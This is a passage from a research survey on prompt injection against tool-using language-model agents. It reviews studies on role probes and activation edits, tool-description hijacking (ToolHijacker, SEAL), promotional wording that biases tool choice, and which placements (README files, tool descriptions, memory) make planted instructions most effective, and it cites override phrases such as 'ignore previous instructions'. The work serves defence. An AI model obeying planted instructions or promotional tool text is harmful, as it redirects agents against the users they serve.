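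If quoted commands were usually data in such prompts, a probe could succeed just by detecting quotation marks. In the hardest test, the researchers therefore swapped the formats between training and evaluation, so if quoted commands were data in training, they were instructions in evaluation. A probe that relied on quotation marks would fail this test, but the actual probe reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508.

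Format therefore doesn't explain the result, but the user's request might. In these prompts, the request determines whether a command is an instruction or data, so the probe may partly detect whether the model is about to do a task or write a summary.

The patching experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B had four steps:

1. The researchers averaged the states for instructions and for data at a given layer, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. They call the result the role direction, d.
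2. They prepared 100 separate pairs of prompts in which the model had to name either a weather tool or a calculator. The donor prompt asked about the weather and the recipient prompt asked for a calculation.
3. At the recipient's last token, they moved the state h along d until it matched the donor's state h_D in that direction, and left the rest of h unchanged: h′ = h + d (d · (h_D − h)).
4. They compared the two tools' scores and counted a flip if the weather tool took the lead.

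They also tried copying the whole donor state, and copying everything except the part along d. The table shows how often each patch flipped the choice.

| Layer | Whole donor state | Role direction only | Everything except the role direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Probes could read role at earlier layers than those where the patch began to work, hence the paper's title.

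The donor and recipient in this experiment were both direct requests from the user, so they had the same role and differed in the tool they needed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that changing a passage's role changes the tool the model picks. Yu and colleagues accept that the patch tests sensitivity along the direction and does not isolate role. Patching along this one direction reproduced just over 80% of the effect that patching the whole state had on the scores. A pure role signal should hardly differ between two user requests, so the direction probably also carries information about the requested tool.

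The patches were also far stronger than any note is likely to be. Patching along the role direction at layers 18 to 22 changed the gap between the two tools' scores by 29 to 39 units. The added statements that Liao and colleagues tested in other models shifted the log-odds of the correct answer by one to two, on a roughly comparable measure.

### Editing the state during an attack

Yu and colleagues then tested planted commands in AgentDojo's Slack environment. They paired runs with the same user task and tool-output layout, where the model had followed the planted command in one run and resisted it in the other. They copied the layer 20 state at the position just before the next action from the hijacked runs into the resisted ones, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 65.4%. Random edits and copies at other positions gave only 5.6% to 7.5%. The reverse swap lowered the ASR of the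 hijacked runs to 15.2%. A single state can therefore largely determine the outcome, but it contains everything that differed between the two runs, possibly including a decision the model had already made.

To find a more specific cause, the researchers pushed states back along a single direction, without a donor. On a set of simple constructed attacks, pushing back along the role direction lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's attack success rate from 46% to 26%. It had almost no effect on 240 Slack attacks. The table compares the role direction with a random direction and with one computed from other hijacked and resisted runs in the same environment.

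| Edit | ASR on Qwen-2.5-7B | ASR on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 32.5% |
| Role direction | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Random direction | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Direction from Slack runs | 21.2% | 19.5% |

The role direction did contain some information about these attacks. On a separate set of AgentDojo runs, it distinguished hijacked from resisted runs with an AUROC of 0.727 at layer 20, the layer the researchers edited in Qwen. Evidently, a signal can help predict whether an attack succeeds even when editing that signal does little to change the outcome.

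The direction from Slack runs worked better, but it may encode any difference between following and resisting a command. The edit was also forceful. A strength of 1 would have returned a state to its average on harmless prompts, but the researchers used 32 on Qwen, which pushes the state far past that average.

The position of the edit made a large difference. In another set of 96 attacks on Qwen, the ASR was 84.4% before any edit. Editing the token just before the next action lowered it to 31.3%, and editing the planted text lowered it to 28.1%, while editing a random token barely changed it (83.3%). Single-token edits were less reliable at later layers in long runs. In runs of three or more steps, the ASR was 38.6% after an edit at layer 20 but 84.1% after one at layer 24. The planted text stays in the context, so the model may draw on it again after a local edit. Consistent with this,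 editing the entire tool output at layer 24 lowered the overall ASR to 32.3%, compared with 54.2% for a single token.

A direction that worked for one source of planted text did not work well for others either. A direction from constructed tool outputs lowered the ASR in that setting from 85.2% to 15.4% but barely affected attacks through Slack messages or stored memories. A memory direction lowered the ASR of memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5% but had little effect elsewhere. Even within AgentDojo, applying a Slack direction to the office workspace lowered the ASR only from 31.2% to 30.5%.

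The probe could still identify role across sources. Its AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958 after the researchers removed the information that identified the source. These models seem to represent role in a similar way wherever the text comes from, but the edits that change their behaviour depend on the source.

### Tracing individual features

Yu and colleagues chose a direction in advance and tested it. Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use* instead starts from a successful attack on Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and traces backwards using attribution graphs. These graphs estimate how strongly features affect one another and the next token. Features are internal patterns that sometimes match a recognisable concept. The work is exploratory and examines only a few prompts in detail.

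In one case based on InjecAgent, the user asked for information and the tool result contained an instruction to send an email. In the graph, the model's second tool call traced back to the marker that opened its first, legitimate call. The model may therefore have been repeating a pattern from earlier in the conversation as much as following the planted instruction. Repetition can't be the full explanation, because all 544 prompts of this type had the same structure and most of the attacks failed.

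Comparing prompts gave clearer results than the graphs did. Attacks worked more often when the tool returned a single text field than when it returned richer data. They succeeded much less often when Zenity Labs moved the tool result out of the assistant's turn and into a separate role. When Zenity also described the tools in a standard function-calling format, the average attack success rate was 7.5%. Explicitly naming the attacker's tool made attacks more likely to succeed on this model, though Zenity had seen the opposite on one closed commercial model.

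In one case, adding a title field to a browser tool's result stopped an attack and strongly activated a feature that promotes the word "I", which often starts a refusal. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model again made the tool call the attacker wanted. They could not trace how the title activated the feature, because most of the path ran through parts of the graph with no clear meaning.

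In the email case, amplifying two features that seemed related to email reduced the probability of a tool call from 76.2% to 38.1%, but suppressing them also reduced it, to 45.7%. An edit can evidently change the output just by disrupting the model, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence of what a feature does.

### Small models and overt commands

Most of these experiments used small models because researchers need full access to the parameters. The patching and editing of attacks used models with at most nine billion parameters, the tool-vector tests used models with up to 27 billion, and Ye and colleagues ran their role probes on models with 20 to 120 billion. Outside researchers can usually observe only the behaviour of closed commercial models. In a June 2026 account of their work, Ye and colleagues write that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect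 that these models have learned to discount text that resembles their own reasoning and still don't identify roles correctly, but confirming this would require examining their internals.

The tool vector closest to a model's state doesn't reliably show which tool the model will choose. On 20 multi-step airline tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced each model's tool call with the tool whose vector was closest to its state. Across five models, this changed the task success rate by between −30 and +5 percentage points. If the closest vector had simply reflected the model's choice, the replacement would have made little difference. A separate program that saw only the text of a request identified the right tool about as well as the tool vectors did, so the vectors may partly capture the request's topic.

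Role confusion plausibly explains how overt commands work, and nearly all the attacks in these experiments were overt commands. The sentence in the travel guide may work without role confusion. A model can correctly treat "FareSearch is the tool for flight searches" as information from a document and still act on it, just as the models tested by Parkinson and colleagues used privilege labels that contained no command. Ye and colleagues speculate, with only some early testing, that the enthusiastic tone of a product page could similarly make an agent more inclined to recommend a purchase even if the page gives no order.

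## Can a tool's own description act as the planted instruction?

A tool description is a context note that the model has to read, written by someone with a stake in the choice. An agent choosing between RouteSearch and FareSearch usually knows only their descriptions, so it can't ignore them the way it could ignore a remark in a travel guide and still find a flight. The company that supplies FareSearch writes its description and gains whenever an agent picks the tool.

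Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which outside servers offer tools and their descriptions. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, point out that this exposes the model to text from the tool's provider at every step. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, note from earlier work on MCP that a server can change a tool's description after the agent has approved the tool. Checking the description only at installation therefore gives limited protection.

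### Promotion, command and poisoning

*Promotion* is a claim about a tool's quality, for instance that FareSearch is reliable, popular or well maintained. A *command* is an instruction to use FareSearch whatever its merits. *Poisoning* uses one tool's description to make the model misuse another tool. For example, the description of a currency converter could contain an instruction to email every itinerary to an outside address. The model reads that description even if the user never needs to convert currency.

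Promotion is the hardest of these to call an attack, since an honest supplier could write the same sentence about reliability. Poisoning is clearly hostile but can be hard to trace. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack called MCP-ITP, in which a poisoned tool's description makes the agent call legitimate tools without ever calling the poisoned tool itself. A log of tool calls would then not include the tool that caused the harm.

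Definitions of "tool poisoning" vary. Zhou and colleagues use the term for any text that manipulates the choice of tool, whether in a description or in returned content. This includes text that gets the model to choose the attacker's own tool.

### Uneven choice without an attacker

Models favor some tools over equivalent ones even when nobody is trying to influence them. *BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 50 tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services, arranged in ten groups of five. The tools in each group do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language, and each group had 100 requests that any of its tools could handle. The researchers ran every request five times, rotating the list of tools between runs so that each tool appeared at the top once.

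Their measure compares the model's choices with an even split. If K tools can do the job and tool i receives a share Pᵢ of the calls, then

bias = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|.

The result is the share of calls that would have to move to another tool to make the split even. If one of five tools gets 60% of the calls and the others get 10% each, the bias is 0.4. If one tool gets every call, the bias is 0.8, the maximum for five tools. Blankenstein and colleagues applied the formula once to the tools (API bias) and once to the positions in the list (position bias).

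| Model | API bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

These are older models, and the two columns need to be read together. A model that always called the first tool listed would have a position bias of 0.8 and an API bias of zero, because every tool came first equally often. DeepSeek's low API bias probably reflects how often it fell back on list order, and is not evidence of fairness. In the researchers' data, position mattered most in groups where no tool was a clear favourite.

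A developer can cancel position bias by shuffling the list before each request. API bias is harder to remove because it comes from the tools' names and descriptions and from the model's training. The researchers scrambled these texts one at a time and measured how far the choices moved, on the same scale as before. For Gemini, scrambling every tool's description and parameter text moved 0.45 of the choices. Scrambling only the description of the most often chosen tool moved almost as many, 0.42, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least often chosen tools moved 0.34. Changing names had smaller and less consistent effects. GPT-3.5's choices moved less overall, but they also depended more on descriptions than on names or parameters.

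The best predictor of how often models chose a tool was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, but a regression on this and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation in selection rates. Models still showed some preference among tools when the researchers scrambled names, descriptions and parameter text together. Training may explain part of this preference. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens filled with one tool's details, that tool's share of calls in its group rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still far from dominant.

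Five of the models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 235B) tended to favour the same tools. This matters to a supplier, who can write only one description but may have customers using many different models. A description that leads one of these five models to pick a tool has a fair chance of working on the others.

### What a supplier gains by editing a description

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, tested promotion directly. They took simple cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test in which a model gets one request and one suitable tool, and added a second tool with the same interface and an edited description. They ran every case twice, once with the edited tool listed before the original and once with it listed after, so position bias could not favour either.

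Faghih and colleagues define a tool's correct usage rate as the share of cases in which the model called the tool with the right arguments and made no wrong call to it. One response can count for both tools, so the two rates don't have to add up to 100%.

Some edits added assertive wording, claims of active maintenance, usage examples, well-known company names or numerical claims. Others changed the description's length, tone or language. Assertive wording had the largest effect of any single edit, with GPT-4.1 using the edited tools up to seven times as often as the originals. Combining several edits had an even larger effect, and with the most effective descriptions, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool over ten times as often as the original.

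If a model always called exactly one of two tools, a ratio of ten to one would mean about 91 calls in 100 for the edited tool and 9 for the original. In the earlier softmax example, adding about 2.3 to the edited tool's score would produce the same ratio if the two scores started equal. The conversion is rough, because a model could call both tools and the ratio averages over many different requests.

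The researchers then tested the best edits against one another on 17 models. Assertive wording and combined edits were the most effective overall. Claims of active maintenance worked especially well on proprietary models, while company names and numerical claims had subtler effects. Larger models and models trained to reason were susceptible too. The models in this study are also from 2025 or earlier, and the pooled results don't show which is easiest to influence.

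These findings seem to conflict with those of Blankenstein and colleagues, who found that promotional wording poorly predicted a tool's popularity. Much of the difference comes from the methods. Blankenstein and colleagues looked for correlations among 50 existing tools, which differed in many ways at once and may not have varied much in how promotional their descriptions were. Faghih and colleagues changed a tool's description while keeping its function the same. Their experiment is better evidence that promotional wording can change which tool a model picks, though it can't show how much such wording contributes to the uneven selection of tools in real marketplaces.

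Blankenstein and colleagues also tried taking the final choice away from the main model. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, read the list and returned every tool that could do the job, and the software then picked one of those at random. Of the tools the smaller model returned, 99.6% were suitable, but it missed 11% of the suitable tools on the list. Calls spread much more evenly as a result. One weather tool stayed underused, perhaps because the model had trouble calling it correctly.

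Under this scheme, a boast in FareSearch's description would not get it picked more often once both flight tools had passed the filter. But the filter relies on descriptions, and the study covered ordinary differences in wording, with no attacker trying to get an unsuitable tool past it. A supplier could also list several near-identical tools and receive a share of the calls for each.

### Getting retrieved, then getting selected

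The travel agent has four tools, so the model can read all their descriptions. A system with thousands of tools usually can't fit every description in the context. Instead, a separate program called a retriever first finds the descriptions most similar to the user's request, and the model chooses from that short list. A malicious tool is then used only if the retriever includes it and the model picks it.

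ToolHijacker, the attack that Shi and colleagues developed, aims at both. The retriever converts the request and each description into lists of numbers and keeps the k descriptions closest to the request, normally five in these tests. The attacker looks for a description d that maximises

(1/m) × Σ 1[ E(qᵢ, Top-k(qᵢ; D ∪ {d})) = d ].

Here q₁ to qₘ are sample requests for the task the attacker wants to capture, and D is the set of other tools. Top-k is the retriever's short list for a request, and E is the model's choice from that list. The term in square brackets is 1 if the model chooses the malicious tool and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate (ASR) over the sample requests.

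Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the kind of task but very little about the target system. The attacker can't see the other tools, the users' exact requests or the number of tools on the short list, and can't query the retriever or the model. The attacker therefore computes all the quantities in the formula on a substitute system built with different tools and models. The resulting description has one part written for the retriever and another for the model.

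The main test used 100 differently worded requests for each of seven tasks, in two tool libraries, MetaTool (199 tools) and ToolBench (9,650 tools). The table gives the ASR for the version of the attack in which a language model writes and revises the description.

| Model | MetaTool | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.1% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 98.1% | 77.6% |
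| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.7% | 89.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 85.1% |

Without the malicious tool, these models chose a suitable tool in 87% to 100% of cases. A second version of the attack, which uses the internal calculations of open-weight models, had success rates between 70% and 100%. The table's results for Llama-3.3-70B make the attack look somewhat more effective than it is, because the attacker also used that model as the substitute for the target when preparing the description. The results for Claude and GPT are better evidence that a description prepared on one model works on another.

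All eight models date from 2023 or 2024. The test prompt also told them to choose exactly one tool from the list and output only its name, so they couldn't reason in writing or decline. An agent that can do either might behave differently, but the table can't show whether it would do better.

The retrieval step short-listed the malicious tool for every MetaTool request and for 95% of ToolBench requests, where it was among 9,650 other tools. Shi and colleagues also tested the parts of the tool's description separately, on one MetaTool task with GPT-4o, to see what each contributed.

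| Text in the malicious description | On the short list | Chosen by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Only the part for the retriever | 100% | 5% |
| Only the part for the model | 65% | 63% |

When the description was written only to match the task, the tool always made the short list shown to the model, but the model rarely chose it over the legitimate tools. When the description contained only the part written for the model, the tool made the short list for 65% of requests, and GPT-4o chose it for 63%. The conditional attack success rate (ASR), counted only over requests where the model could see the tool, was therefore about 97%. The two parts had less distinct roles in the other version of the attack. Its text for the model was enough to put the tool on the short list for 99% of requests, but GPT-4o chose it for only 16%.

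Retrieval may also explain why plain commands fail. Shi and colleagues tried a description that simply ordered the model to choose the tool, and GPT-4o chose it for only 4% of MetaTool requests and 27% of ToolBench requests. With an order to ignore previous instructions, the rates were 0.4% and 15%. The researchers attribute these low rates to the retriever, which rarely shortlists such descriptions because they don't resemble any request. GPT-4o may therefore have resisted very little. In a system that shows the model every description, these commands would always reach it, so the success rates measured here would be a poor guide to the danger.

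Defences that teach a model to separate instructions from data did not stop the attack. One of them, StruQ, trains a model to follow instructions only in the part of the input reserved for them, but the attack succeeded against it 99.7% of the time. This is possibly because the model is supposed to use descriptions to choose a tool, so a false claim in one can affect the choice without being obeyed as a command, like the sentence in the travel guide.

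### Malicious tools in longer tasks

The ToolHijacker and description-edit experiments tested a single tool choice. In a longer task, the model chooses tools repeatedly as its context fills with earlier results, and a malicious description may lose influence. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a tool disguised as a translator. Its description contained an instruction to call the tool whenever a retrieved text included a certain damaged passage. The task lasted 20 rounds. The researchers varied the round in which the damaged passage appeared and ran the task 20 times for each position.

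They call an attack ε-persistent if, in every round where its condition holds, the agent calls the malicious tool with probability at least ε, so the attack's worst round determines ε. By this standard, the simple attack was close to useless on most of the models they tried. Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the tool from the start. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B called it in some early rounds, but its call rate soon fell to almost zero.

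Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models failed to mention the damaged text in their written reasoning, and so never connected it with the tool. To check, they inserted a short phrase about the damaged text at the start of the model's reasoning, without changing the rest of the context. Qwen-2.5-7B then called the malicious tool in at least about 90% of runs in every round. This shows that the phrase is enough to restore the attack. It is weaker evidence about why the attack had failed, because the phrase also strongly pushes the model to deal with the damaged text immediately.

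Their own attack, SEAL, is designed to make the model write such a phrase unprompted. In the pattern-triggered version, the attacker publishes a malicious tool and plants an optimised string in material the agent will retrieve. In the contradiction-triggered version, the optimised text is in the tool's description, and the attack is meant to take effect when other tools return conflicting information.

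The main comparison used seven tasks built on MCP tools. The researchers created one trial for each round after the first, with the trigger appearing in that round, which gave 52 trials per attack and model. The totals below are calculated from the rates they report for each task.

| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain injected instruction | 13 of 52 (25%) | 29 of 52 (56%) |
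| GAPMA, an attack based on advertising | 7 of 52 (13%) | 9 of 52 (17%) |
| Simple malicious description | 4 of 52 (8%) | 38 of 52 (73%) |
| SEAL, triggered by a pattern | 39 of 52 (75%) | 47 of 52 (90%) |
| SEAL, triggered by a contradiction | 41 of 52 (79%) | 40 of 52 (77%) |

The totals only partly support the claim that simple attacks fade in longer tasks. They did fade on Qwen-2.5-7B, but on Llama-3.1-8B the simple description worked in almost three-quarters of trials, and the contradiction version of SEAL barely improved on it. Each task also had only five to nine trials, so one changed outcome could move its success rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

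GAPMA belongs to MPMA, a set of attacks that use advertising strategies to make an agent prefer a particular MCP tool. Its low totals are compatible with the large effects that Faghih and colleagues found. They gave the model two tools that could both do the job, and advertising should help most in that situation. Here, the agent had to call the malicious tool in one specific round of a task that mostly called for other tools, so it was probably much less likely to pick the attacker's tool to begin with.

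Zhou and colleagues also prepared SEAL on the two small models and tried it on larger ones, including the newer commercial models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They report that the pattern version remained effective on both, but the contradiction version transferred less well. The pattern version also requires more of the attacker, who must both get a malicious tool installed and place text where one of the agent's legitimate tools will retrieve it.

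## Does it matter where the note sits?

A supplier who wants the travel agent to use FareSearch could put the same sentence in FareSearch's description, the company travel guide, an email or the agent's memory. Each place is an injection surface. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant their attacks in content that tools return, so their scores don't directly measure how a model treats planted text elsewhere. To isolate the effect of location, researchers keep the wording the same and change only where it appears.

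### One text in 36 places

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built three test environments, for coding, general tool use and office work, with ten user tasks in each. The tasks are long so that the agent reads many sources in a single run. A tool-use task joins six to eight AgentDojo tasks, and a coding task joins two to five problems from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. The office tasks span GitHub (code review), Slack (chat), Confluence (wiki pages) and Jira (issue tracking).

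The environments have 36 surfaces in total: 19 for coding, 13 for tool use and four for office work. On each surface, the researchers put the planted text at the start, in the middle or at the end. They used 24 attacker goals, from listing files to transferring money, and kept the text for each goal the same everywhere. Scripts checked the resulting files, accounts and messages to decide whether an attack had worked, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement. The main measure is conditional ASR, so a surface can't look safe just because the agent didn't open it.

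In the coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the planted text 2.6 times as often when it was in a README or TODO file as when it was in a code or data file. A README introduces a software project, and a TODO file lists the remaining work. Guo and colleagues call this kind of difference the trust region effect. They did not examine the model's internal states, so "trust" only describes the pattern.

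Results differ greatly between attacker goals, which the average does not show. The table gives the conditional ASR for six of the seven coding goals, with tool descriptions added for comparison.

| Attacker's goal | README | TODO | Code file | Data file | Tool description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all files and save the list | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% | 100% |
| Add an insecure database function | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% | 97% |
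| Copy the system's account file | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| Write a biased scholarship function | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% | 100% |
| Add a destructive command shortcut | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Delete the system's account file | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The seventh goal, fetching an attacker's webpage and following its instructions, never succeeded from any of the four file types. Nearly all of the documentation files' advantage comes from the first two goals, which resemble ordinary development work. Over the other five, the average success rate is 2.1% for README and TODO files and 2.6% for code and data files. A better location evidently helps when the model is already fairly likely to follow the planted instruction, as the margin account would predict.

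The test also favored documentation, because every coding task began by asking the agent to look around the project and skim the relevant files, including any documentation. A request like that from the user arguably gives the documentation some authority, and the gap might be smaller without it.

The tool-description column covers text at the end of the description of the tool the agent uses to run commands. GPT-5.4 followed this text about as often as text at the end of the user's request, and more often for the command shortcut (100% against 67%). It still isn't necessarily the easiest route for an attacker, because far fewer outsiders can edit the description of an agent's main tool than can propose a change to a public README.

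In the office tasks, a phishing notice succeeded in 23% of cases on GitHub, 17% on Slack, 9% on Confluence and never on Jira. In the tool-use tasks, Guo and colleagues break down the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that follows planted text much more readily. Its conditional ASR was 55% to 64% for webpages and reviews, depending on the group of attacker goals, and 19% to 36% for emails.

### Start, middle or end

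Within a surface, the end was the most effective position on average, although in coding the difference is too small to mean much.

| Environment | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office work | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

Guo and colleagues suggest a recency effect, since text at the end of a tool result is the last thing the model reads before it acts. If that is right, a sentence about FareSearch would work best as the last line of the travel guide, just before the agent picks a flight search. File length seems to matter less. Across 15 files, GPT-5.4 followed the text slightly less often in longer ones, but the correlation could be chance (−0.34, p = 0.22).

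Location can matter as much as wording. In tests on GPT-4o, the researchers compared the same text on a randomly chosen surface and on the surface that had worked best in earlier runs. On user tasks not included in those runs, the better surface raised the conditional ASR from 38.8% to 77.1%, and optimising the wording then added only 4.7 points. On new attacker goals, the better surface raised it only from 25.6% to 34.7%, and optimising the wording then took it to 62.7%. The test sets were small (24 and 30 cases), but the results suggest that knowledge of good locations carries over to new tasks better than to new goals.

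Asking a model where an attack would work is not a reliable substitute for testing. When GPT-5.4 chose the location in the tool-use tasks, its first choice succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for a fixed ranking based on past results. GPT-5.4 did better than the ranking at some points in the office tasks and about as well as the ranking in the coding tasks.

### The weak spot differs by model

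GPT-4o was most susceptible to planted instructions in webpages, local files and reviews. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to those in cloud-drive documents and calendar entries. In coding, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.6 tended to follow instructions in documentation more than those in code or data. Some of the eight models in the study followed planted instructions so rarely that location made almost no difference.

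Gemini 3.1 Pro read the README and TODO files in under 5% of its coding runs, but the code and data files in 77% to 88%. When it opened the README or TODO files, it often obeyed the planted text, though this happened in too few runs for a stable estimate. An attack's chance of success is the chance that the agent reads the planted text multiplied by the chance that it then obeys, so a README can be a poor place for an attack even if agents are most likely to obey text they read there.

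### When the safer model becomes the riskier one

Testing one surface would be enough to rank models correctly if they all shared the same weak spots. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) checked this with 13 models and AgentDojo's four suites. They gave the agent an extra, attacker-controlled tool and put identical text either in the tool's description or in the result it returns. They kept the user's task, the attacker's goal and the scoring the same.

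For two of the models, the average attack success rates over the four suites were as follows.

| Location of the text | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Model that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 8.8% | 54.9% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Tool description | 74.6% | 6.8% | GPT-4.1 |

A developer who tested only notes planted in tool results would pick Gemini 3 Flash, and might then use it in an agent that loads tool descriptions from strangers.

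The 13 models form 78 pairs, and 35 of these (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%) reversed order between the ranking for tool results and the ranking for tool descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would reverse, so for this group of models, the ranking for tool results was almost no help in predicting the ranking for tool descriptions. The share of reversed pairs ranged from 38.5% in the travel suite to 57.7% in the office workspace.

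Many of these reversals involve models with similar scores, and a reversed order doesn't mean that most models have a large hidden weakness. Sakib and colleagues found that a model's risk was on average 9.1 percentage points higher on its worse surface than on tool results, but the median difference was only 1.4 points. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the mean difference. GPT-5.4 didn't carry out the attack in any of 403 attempts through tool results, but did so in 18% to 41% of attempts through tool descriptions, depending on the suite. In coding tests by Guo and colleagues, attacks through tool descriptions were also far more effective against GPT-5.4 than attacks through files.

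The model always sees a tool's description, but it sees the tool's result only if it calls the tool. Sakib and colleagues counted all attempts, whether or not the model read the text. This weakens the comparison and could affect the rankings. It isn't clear, for example, how much GPT-5.4's 0% reflects resistance.

A model's weaker surface was fairly consistent across task types. Using three suites to predict the weaker surface in the fourth was right in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%). Always guessing tool results would have been right in 31 cases, or 34 counting ties, so the gain is moderate. Predicting from other companies' models did worse than testing tool results every time.

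A small replication outside AgentDojo, with four simple scenarios run five times each, only partly matched the AgentDojo results. Gemini 3 Flash followed every instruction planted in a description and none planted in a tool result, and GPT-4.1 again followed those in tool results more often. Llama 3.3 70B had followed an average of about 32% of instructions in tool results and 5% in descriptions in AgentDojo, but the pattern reversed in the replication, to 25% in tool results and 75% in descriptions. The more vulnerable location may therefore depend on the scenario as well as the model. The main experiment also used only one family of attack text, and Sakib and colleagues found that models varied more by attacker goal than by location.

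### Early and late notes

A note can also appear early or late in a task. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, moving the planted text from the first tool result to the fourth lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 60% to 0%. But in an experiment with a quite different design, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 followed a note about equally often whether it read the surface containing the note first or last.

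| | Depth study | Read-order test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 |
| User tasks | 20, each with a planned sequence of three tools | One, with four applications to read |
| Runs | 20 per position | 360 per position |
| What changes | Which tool's result contains the note | The order in which the agent reads the applications |
| Runs counted | All | Only those in which the agent read the note |

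The last row explains most of the disagreement. In the depth study, many agents finished before they reached the note. In one calendar task, the agent answered after looking up the user's meetings, so it never called the contact tool that held the attack. The table separates reading the note from following it, but the number of agents that read it is an estimate based on how many tools each agent called.

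| Position of the note | Runs that read it | Runs that followed it | Overall ASR | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If agents that read the note had followed it 67% of the time at every position, the overall attack success rate would still have fallen from 60% to about 23% at the second and third positions. The fourth and fifth positions lie outside the planned sequence, so an agent reached them only by making extra calls. Allowing the agent seven turns instead of five didn't help the attacker, because agents stopped once they had an answer.

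Tasks that need a second tool support this reading. To summarise a financial report, an agent has to find the file and then open it. In the four file tasks, the attack succeeded twice when the note was in the first result and three times when it was in the second, so a later note was no less effective when the agent had a reason to read it.

The conditional ASR also falls, from 67% to 29% by the third position, which reading alone can't explain. The depth study suggests that earlier harmless results might establish what the task is about and make a later command seem irrelevant. But the 29% is two runs out of seven, too few to distinguish from 67% with any confidence. The runs that got that far also involved different tasks. Each position also put the note in a different tool, and a contact list may be a less convincing place for a command than a calendar.

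Guo and colleagues designed their read-order test to remove these problems. They rewrote the instructions for one office task to produce all 24 possible reading orders of GitHub, Slack, Confluence and Jira, so each application came first, second, third and last equally often. With five attacker goals and three positions within each application, the test had 1,440 runs. The conditional ASR was 6.8% when the agent read the planted text first, 3.5% when it came second, 5.4% when it came third and 4.9% when it came last, with overlapping margins of error.

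At rates this low, though, an effect of order would be hard to detect. Given the intervals, the true rate could be twice as high for a note in first place as for one in last. The differences between applications in the same runs, from 6.9% for Slack to 1.4% for Jira, weren't much clearer. The test makes a steep decline unlikely for GPT-5.4 on this task, but it can't show whether GPT-4o-mini would have kept following late notes if it had read them.

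Another result from the coding environment suggests that the note has less influence in longer tasks, even when the agent reads it. GPT-5.4's conditional ASR was 23.8% on tasks with one problem, 12.2% with two or three, and 10.7% with four or five. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that the influence of malicious tool descriptions faded on some models. The short and long tasks also differed in content, so length may not be the whole cause.

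A note can influence the choice between RouteSearch and FareSearch only if the agent reads it before calling a flight search. The travel guide is a good place for the note because the user asked the agent to check it first. The agent would see a note in the booking confirmation too late.

### Notes that pass through memory

A note in memory can outlast the task in which it arrived, but it may have to survive several steps first, because an agent often summarises what it reads before storing it. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, tracked those steps by putting a unique code in each planted command. The code showed whether a model had received the command, written it to memory, passed it to a second agent and included it in an outgoing message. The models had to summarise material and email a report to a supervisor, while the attacker wanted a report sent elsewhere.

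The table shows how often the attack succeeded without any added defence.

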